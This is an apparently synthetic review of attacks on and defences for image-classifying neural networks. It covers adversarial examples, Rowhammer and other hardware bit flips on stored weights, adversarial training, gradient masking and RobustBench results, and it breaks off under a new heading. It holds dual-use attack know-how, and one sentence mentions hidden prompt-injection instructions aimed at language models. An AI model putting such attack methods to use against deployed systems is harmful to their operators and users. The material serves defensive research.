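# Defences against adversarial inputs and hardware fault attacks on neural networks

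## Two ways to attack a neural network: its inputs and its hardware

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in the photograph. Millions of stored numbers, called weights, determine which output each input produces. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large collection of examples correctly. The weights then stay fixed in a computer's memory while the network is in use. The network can be written as f(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights, and an attacker can tamper with either. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Fault injection* means deliberately causing hardware errors, for example by disturbing the memory, voltage or clock. In the attacks covered here, these errors usually change the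 weights.

Adversarial examples came to wide notice in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

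Hardware attacks on neural networks grew out of research on computer memory. Main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs showed that a program that accesses one row repeatedly can drain charge from neighbouring rows before the next refresh, flipping stored bits from 0 to 1 or the reverse. They found the effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013, as Kim, Daly and colleagues recount in *RowHammer* (2016). By 2019 several groups had targeted the weights of neural networks with such flips, and researchers later produced them in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks.

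### Two searches for the worst change

Both attacks are searches for the most harmful change within some limit. Harm is usually measured by the loss L, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, which is large when the network's output is far from the correct label y. The two searches are shown side by side below.

| | Attack on the input | Attack on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search | max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) | max over w′ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w′), yᵢ) |
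| Limit on the change | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | d_H(w′, w) ≤ k |

The left-hand problem is central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The attacker changes the input by δ, which can be any change from an allowed set. The right-hand problem follows *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021). The attacker replaces the stored weights w with altered weights w′, and the Hamming distance d_H counts the bits in which the two differ. The attacker may flip at most k bits in total and, in that paper's version, at most one in any single weight.

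The sum on the right is there because an attacker who works on weights looks for one set of flips that does damage across a whole batch of images, whereas an attacker who works on inputs normally solves a new problem for each image. The flips then affect every later user until someone reloads the weights. Both searches also have a targeted form, in which the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises the loss with respect to t.

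The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the most common for images, every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 measure is ordinary Euclidean distance, which permits a big change in a few pixels or a small one in many. The ℓ0 measure counts how many input values changed, and the Hamming distance counts how many bits changed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a sign. They keep the budgets because they are exact, and because a network that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

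### Many small changes to an input

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why a change too small to see can have an effect. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, they can raise the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

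A colour image in CIFAR-10, the standard test set for this research, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. The set contains 60,000 such images in ten classes. In this example, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, traces the use of this ε as the CIFAR-10 benchmark to the work of Mądry and colleagues. With these values, the score moves by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If the classifier assigns "cat" to scores above zero and "dog" to scores below, it will now label any cat with a score under 0.96 as "dog".

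Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the score typically moves by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than in the worst case (the ratio is the square root of 3,072). The attacker's advantage therefore grows with the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with the same mean weight size, the worst-case change in the score is about 47.

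The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is much larger than 8/255 but leaves the digits legible. For deep networks, they replaced the sign of the weight with the sign of the gradient, which gives the direction to change each input to raise the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the basis of most later attacks, repeats this in small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each step.

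The linear explanation assumes that a deep network behaves as a linear function between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network switched from one linear function to another more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still calls the explanations so far "attempts".

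### One large change to a weight

Attacks on weights, by contrast, make very few changes, but each change can be very large. How large depends on the format in which the computer stores the weight.

Many networks store weights as 8-bit integers in a format called two's complement. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. The weight 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The hardware multiplies the integer by a fixed step size, so if the step is 0.001, the flip changes the weight from 0.005 to −0.123. This error is serious but bounded. Stutz and colleagues point out that flipping the top bit always changes a weight by half the range that the format can represent.

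A single bit flip can change a weight by much more in floating-point formats. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits that the exponent scales. The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. The format adds 15 to every exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 14, or 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which stands for an exponent of 15. The weight is now 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest digit bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, a difference too small to notice.

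With the affected pixel at half brightness, the integer flip moves the linear score by 0.064, so about fifteen such flips, all moving the score in the same direction, have the same effect as the 3,072 small pixel changes. The floating-point flip moves the score by more than 16,000, which no combination of ordinary inputs and weights could offset.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits one at a time in the weights of 19 image classifiers, which stored them as 32-bit floating-point numbers. In most of the networks, at least one single-bit flip reduced accuracy by more than 90% relative to the undamaged network. In a digit classifier small enough to test every bit, 10,972 of the 21,840 weights contained at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth, again in relative terms. The harmful bits were mainly exponent bits. All 21,840 weights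 together occupy about 700,000 bits, so flipping one at random had at least about a 1.6% chance of doing that much damage.

### What attackers need and what they want

An attack on the input requires little more than control of the input. Anyone who uploads a picture, sends a file to a malware scanner or puts a sticker on a road sign has that control. Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. An attacker with *white-box access* knows its design and all its weights, and can compute gradients. An attacker with *black-box access* knows neither the design nor the weights, and can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or only the winning class. Black-box attackers often need little access, because adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to defeat one network, then fed them to a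 second, smaller network, which misclassified 20.3% of them despite making no errors on the original images.

Reaching the weights is harder. Rowhammer needs a program running on the same physical machine as the network. Cloud providers routinely make this possible by putting unrelated customers on the same hardware. The operating system's protections do not help, because the attacking program never touches the victim's data directly. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) list the other routes in *BARE-AI*: brief disturbances of the supply voltage or clock signal, electromagnetic pulses, and lasers aimed at the chip. Most of these require physical access, so the natural targets are cameras, vehicles and other devices in the field. Voltage is a partial exception, because an attacker who gains control of the voltage settings can lower the supply until memory starts to fail.

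An attacker with access may still be unable to flip the bit they want. Hong and colleagues distinguish a *surgical* attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended place, from a *blind* one, who causes flips without controlling where they land. Knowing the weights helps a surgical attacker a great deal but barely helps a blind one. The memory also limits which flips are possible. Kim and colleagues found that a given cell fails in only one direction, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The top exponent bit of any floating-point weight smaller than 2 in magnitude is 0, so the disastrous flip described above requires that bit to sit in a cell that can fail from 0 to 1. Stutz and colleagues deliberately ignore such limits and let their attacker flip any bit, because they think a defence should face somewhat stronger attacks than it will meet in practice.

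The easiest aim for an attacker is to cause any error at all, and a harder one is to cause a particular error. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a scanner to pass it as harmless and gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program as malicious. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify adversarial examples as violations of integrity, meaning that the system gives wrong outputs. They treat violations of availability, meaning that the system stops being useful, as a separate category. Hardware attacks can cause either kind of violation. A few bit flips may leave a network guessing at random, or may make it misread one chosen image while its general accuracy hardly changes. Flips outside the weights can crash the machine, and researchers have used Rowhammer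 to take over a whole computer.

Researchers have mostly studied the two threats separately. Carlini and colleagues explain that a study of adversarial examples has to restrict the attacker. Their first example of what an unrestricted attacker might do is flip bits in the network's weights, which they place outside the scope of such defences. Little can therefore be inferred about one attack from a result about the other unless someone has tested both.

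### Random faults and chosen ones

Memory also fails without an attack. Chips vary in manufacture, radiation corrupts memory cells, and engineers sometimes accept errors in order to save energy by running memory at a lower voltage. Stutz and colleagues estimate that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would allow energy savings of roughly 30% in one common type of on-chip memory. They model such faults by giving every bit the same probability p of flipping. To test a network against random faults, one draws many fault patterns from this model and averages the network's accuracy over them.

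Such an average is almost no guide to the effect of *targeted bit flips*, which an attacker places where they do the most damage. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) needed only 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits to ruin an 8-bit network that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to 100 random flips. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so random trials can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Random testing of inputs has the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary searching for it may find it quickly.

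### Measuring a defence

Two numbers describe how well a defended classifier performs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Unlike clean accuracy, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the classifier's true performance under that budget, because a better attack might cause more errors. Testing with a weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is.

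The most common reason a defence appears more robust than it is is *gradient masking*, in which the defence hides the gradients that attacks use without removing the errors they would find. This can happen by accident. A network's last layer computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are very large, the probability of the winning class comes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its scores by a constant. This doesn't change which class wins, so the network was exactly as vulnerable as before, but the gradients no longer rounded to zero and the measured robustness fell.

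Their remedy was *AutoAttack*, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user and has become the standard way to measure the robust accuracy of image classifiers. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the gap between the scores of the correct class and its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, a ratio that does not change when the scores are rescaled. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The last, Square Attack, only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image, and uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly against all four attacks.

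Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and a newer attack that Talluri cites did better on 16 of 20 defended models.

A deeper weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that its designers finished it before they saw the defence. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using any of its details and limited only by the agreed budget and access. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker may adapt again. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay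 secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence may keep a fresh random number secret, but it may not rely on its method staying secret.

Researchers accepted the rule before they learned to apply it well. Hardly any defence papers in 2017 included tests against adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated every one, mostly with attacks simpler than those the defenders had tried. In many of the original tests, the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Since no single attack worked against all thirteen, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, and so a good AutoAttack score cannot replace it. *Lessons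 from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers hostile instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, criticises many academic evaluations in that field for still using attacks that are not adapted to the defence.

Later attacks have also broken defences of the weights. Stutz and colleagues describe a defence that stored weights in binary form, which made the network harder to ruin with the bit-flip attack then in use. Other researchers soon defeated it with a version of that attack designed to produce a chosen wrong class rather than errors in general.

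## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, from 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training has held up better against adaptive attackers than almost any other defence. The idea is to attack the network throughout its training, so that the weights adjust to altered images. Most later work uses the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack on the input, and the outer minimum is ordinary training applied to the loss after that attack. If that loss were close to zero on every training image, no permitted change to any of them could cause an error. The objective does not cover attacks that alter the weights w, so a low loss does not imply resistance to weight faults.

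### One training step

Each step begins with a small batch of images and the network's current weights. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around each image and applies PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; w), y)) )

Here α is the size of each move, and Π brings the result back within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of two brightness levels each and set ε to eight levels. A pixel value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128.

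The second half of the step is a normal weight update, computed at the attacked image:

w ← w − η · ∇_w L(f(x + δ; w), y)

where η is the learning rate. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst δ changes whenever w does. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, says that it does if the loss is smooth and δ is the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

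The method also depends on PGD finding a change close to the worst possible one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients do not lead to.

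"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2018) reported an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training. Small networks that could learn the task with normal training assigned every image to one class under adversarial training.

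### What TRADES trades

An image counts as an error under attack for one of two reasons. Either the network already misclassifies it, or the network classifies it correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method, TRADES, around this split. It minimises

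L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where x′ ranges over the images within the budget of x. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It does not involve the label, which means that unlabelled images can contribute to it. The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

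Zhang and colleagues varied this weight on a small CIFAR-10 network. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy to 81.7%. The second increase reduced clean accuracy slightly more than the first but added only about a third as much robust accuracy. Clean accuracy hardly changed on handwritten digits, a much easier task.

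They also gave an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. The inputs are points on a line, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can always push a point into the next stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack. The example proves that a conflict can exist, but it does not show how much of the lost accuracy on photographs has this cause.

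### How the record rose from 44% to 74%

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and records a lower robust accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. On its CIFAR-10 list at ε = 8/255, a normally trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The table below gives some of the adversarially trained entries. A WideResNet is a standard type of image network, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width.

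| Year | Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues' method) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
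| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The three middle rows, which use the same network, suggest that data made the largest difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an adversarially trained network needs many more. Image generators supplied them. The 2023 entry used half as many generated images as the 2021 entry but did better because its generator was better. The training recipes differ between these rows too, so not all of the 13.6-point rise from 2020 to 2023 is due to data. Network size also has a clear effect. The 2021 paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained three networks on 100 million generated images each. The smallest reached 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%.

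The 2024 entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who set out to learn how much further data, size and computing power could take the method. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, with 6 to 316 million weights and mostly 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

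loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains.

The formula implied that a larger computing budget is best used by increasing N and D at about the same rate, and that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million weights, which reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the record holder. Their own record network then used more weights, data and computation, with over 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training.

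Even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance on the test would take about 10³⁰ operations, or by the paper's estimate about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. It also applies only to this method and this family of networks, and a more efficient method would follow a different curve. Still, scaling alone would be impractical unless the forecast is too high by an enormous factor.

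### Whether people would do better

To test whether the 90% ceiling reflects a limit of the method or of the test, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people labelled 64% correctly on average. If they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling.

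They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the attacked picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle without exceeding the permitted change of eight brightness levels. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

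The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered images, which are only 32 pixels across, so the attack did not cause every human error. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90% does not measure how people would do against an attack designed for them. Even so, a network could score 100% on this test only by giving some pictures labels that no longer fit them. These invalid images make up only about 7% of the whole test set, though, and the network misclassifies 26%, so most of its errors are on images that still fit their labels.

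### MeanSparse under an adapted attack

Two months after that result, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reported 75.28% under AutoAttack. They took the record network and added one operation to it without retraining. Inside a network, each layer computes many intermediate values, called features, in groups called channels. The added operation works on each feature a just before the network's activation functions:

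output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the training set, and α here is a small constant, often about 0.2. Features near the average are replaced by the average itself. The reasoning is that small variations around the mean say little about the class of an image but give an attacker room to work in. Clean accuracy barely changed.

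The operation also masks gradients. Inside the band around μ the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and gives no information about how to move a feature that lies there. A slightly larger change can carry the feature out of the band and make the output jump, but three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients and can fail to find such a change. An attacker can instead use an approximate gradient, which treats the flat band as if it had a slope. When the two PGD attacks in AutoAttack are adapted in this way, RobustBench lists the network at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. A second network rose from 71.07% to 72.08% when MeanSparse was added, then fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack.

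Amini and colleagues knew that their method masked gradients and ran two checks, but neither exposed the problem. The first used Square Attack, which needs no gradients but was too weak to find the errors in question. On their small test network without MeanSparse, it left 57.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 49.1% for the PGD attacks. The second check was an adaptive attack that avoided changing features inside the flat bands, whereas the attack that succeeded went through those bands. The adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the undefended version's 51.6%.

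The 73.71% network was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes and photographs that networks usually process at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual perturbation budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. Swin-L held the record before MeanSparse, with 59.56% robust accuracy and 78.92% clean accuracy. MeanSparse raised robust accuracy to 62.12%, but this was measured only with AutoAttack. Given the CIFAR-10 result, the gain needs to be tested with an attack adapted to MeanSparse before anyone relies on it.

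Larger networks also do better on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Robust accuracy runs from 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million weights to 62.3% for Swin-L, which has 196.5 million. The smallest network also had a shorter training schedule, so size is not the only difference.

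### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the defended network's clean accuracy but not what a normal network would have achieved. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, using several baselines. Some come from public leaderboards for normal classifiers: the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra data. Another is the best normal model available in the year the robust model appeared. The last is a normal network of the same architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method.

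The table gives mean accuracies in per cent and mean gaps in percentage points. Brackets show how many models have an exact architectural match.

| Test and budget | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to best normal model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
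| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

The gap in clean accuracy depends considerably on the baseline. On ImageNet, the gap to the median normal model is 9.48 points, about half the gap to the best. The year of comparison matters little, because the best normal models appeared early and remained the most accurate. These averages also include many old or weak entries. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best normal model.

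Many architectures popular in this field have no published accuracy after normal training, so Bunzel substituted related networks. For WideResNet-70-16, he used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. Such proxies account for 94 of the 184 matches. Removing them makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it cuts the accuracy gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points and leaves only ten models. Training data can differ even when the architectures match exactly. The normal WideResNet figures come from a 2016 paper, whose networks were trained without the millions of generated images used for recent robust models, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy those models lose to adversarial training. The cleanest single comparison is still the one by Mądry and colleagues, who trained the same network both ways and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy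 by 7.9 points.

Part of this loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images whose classification an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Reducing it on the other images badly damaged robustness. One reading is that the first group, like the stripes in Zhang and colleagues' example, lie too close to the decision boundary for the network to protect, and that trying to protect them distorts the boundary for other images. Wang and colleagues' training method, based on this finding, reportedly balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 earlier methods, on networks up to WideResNet-28-10.

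Another approach combines a normal network with a robust one. RobustBench lists such a pair at 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, which is 1.6 points higher and 5.7 points lower, respectively, than the record network. The user has to run both networks on every image.

### The cost in training time

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost of a training step in forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the network from input to output. A normal step costs about three, since computing the gradient for the weights takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, the total is 27:

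- 20 for the attack, at two per step
- 1 to get the network's output on the unaltered image
- 6 for the loss and the weight update, which involve both versions of the image

Each step is therefore nine times as expensive as normal, before counting the larger networks and datasets that robustness needs.

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to train with a one-step attack, which by the same count adds only two passes to the usual three. However, this can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly zero within a few hundred weight updates while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above its clean accuracy. Testing only with the training attack therefore misses the failure and makes the defence look highly successful.

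*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the fixed length of the step. Because every training attack is the same distance from the image, the network can learn to classify correctly at that distance but not at shorter ones. PGD takes smaller steps, so it finds the shorter changes that fool the network. One of the paper's collapsed networks, trained at 8/255, did well against one-step changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255.

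Their method adjusts the length of the attack step by comparing the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. If the two agree, the loss is nearly linear in between and a long step is safe; otherwise, the loss is curved and the next step should be shorter. Each pixel value then moves by a random fraction of the chosen length. The adjustment adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients and the method applies the result to the next batch.

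On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, SORA reached 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two earlier one-step methods stayed below 2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its advantage was smaller, at 18.6% against 17.2% for the better of the two, but its clean accuracy was nine points higher. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest permitted step almost throughout, so it rarely adapted the step length. One-step training already worked reasonably well on that dataset. RobustBench lists a small network from *Fast is better than free* (2020) at 43.21%, close to the 2018 result for a much larger one. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still comes from ten-step training.

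### Changes outside the training budget

The most common objection to adversarial training is that it protects against the changes used in training and much less against others. Size is the easiest difference to test. Amini and colleagues attacked a small network that had been adversarially trained on changes of up to 8/255, without MeanSparse. It classified 68.9% of images correctly at 4/255, 49.1% at 8/255, 28.1% at 12/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. Accuracy falls gradually beyond the training limit, but at twice that limit the network has lost three quarters of the accuracy it had at 8/255. A normally trained network of the same design classified only 4.9% correctly at 2/255 and none at 4/255, so some protection carries over to larger changes.

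Results are similar under a different measure of distance. An ℓ2 budget of about 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 128 brightness levels, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, if the rest of the image is unchanged. The same small network scored 60.0% against ℓ2 attacks without having trained on them. It scored 49.1% against the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained on, but those are a harder test. The 20 models in Bunzel's ℓ2 group average 76.4%, about 16 points higher than the small network's ℓ2 score. Some of them are much larger, so the mismatch in training explains only part of the difference.

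Reznik and colleagues went further from the training conditions by using an image generator to make new pictures instead of slightly altering existing ones. For each of the 1,008 pictures, two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

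The average agreement across the four networks could only be 50%, because on every picture one of the two networks had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. The result does show that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgment than the others. A fairer test uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks have learned something about what people see, but being stable under small pixel changes has not made them categorise pictures as people do.

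## Image filtering and compression before classification

Adversarial training makes the network more stable but takes several times as much computation as normal training. Cleaning each image with a filter before the network classifies it takes less computation. If f is the network, g is the filter and x is the image, the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x), and the same filter can be used with any classifier. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five such filters on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*.

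### How the five filters change an image

The cropping and rescaling defence cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions for them. An attack computes its changes to the picture for exact pixel positions. Cropping shifts those changes and rescaling stretches them, so they no longer line up with the patterns the network responds to.

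Bit-depth reduction, which the detection method feature squeezing also uses, stores each colour value in fewer bits. Guo and colleagues used three bits, which give eight levels instead of 256. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are about 36 brightness steps apart. A value of 100 then rounds to 109, as does every value from 92 to 108, so the filter removes a change of eight steps. A value of 125 also rounds to 109, but an attacker who raises it to 128 makes it round to 146. If pixel values are spread evenly, an eight-step change can push about 44% of them across a rounding boundary, and the filter then enlarges that change to about 36 steps.

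JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, also works by rounding. It represents each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths, most heavily for the fine patterns.

Total variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and looks for the simplest image z that agrees with the rest:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel dropped. TV(z), the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. A speckled perturbation has high total variation, so the minimisation smooths it away, along with some real texture.

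Image quilting rebuilds the input image from pieces of other photographs. For each position, it finds a close match among a million 5-by-5-pixel patches taken from ImageNet's training images, then joins neighbouring patches where the seams show least. The result contains none of the attacker's pixels, but those pixels still determine which patches match best, so the attacker keeps some influence over it.

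### Results when the attacker did not know about the filter

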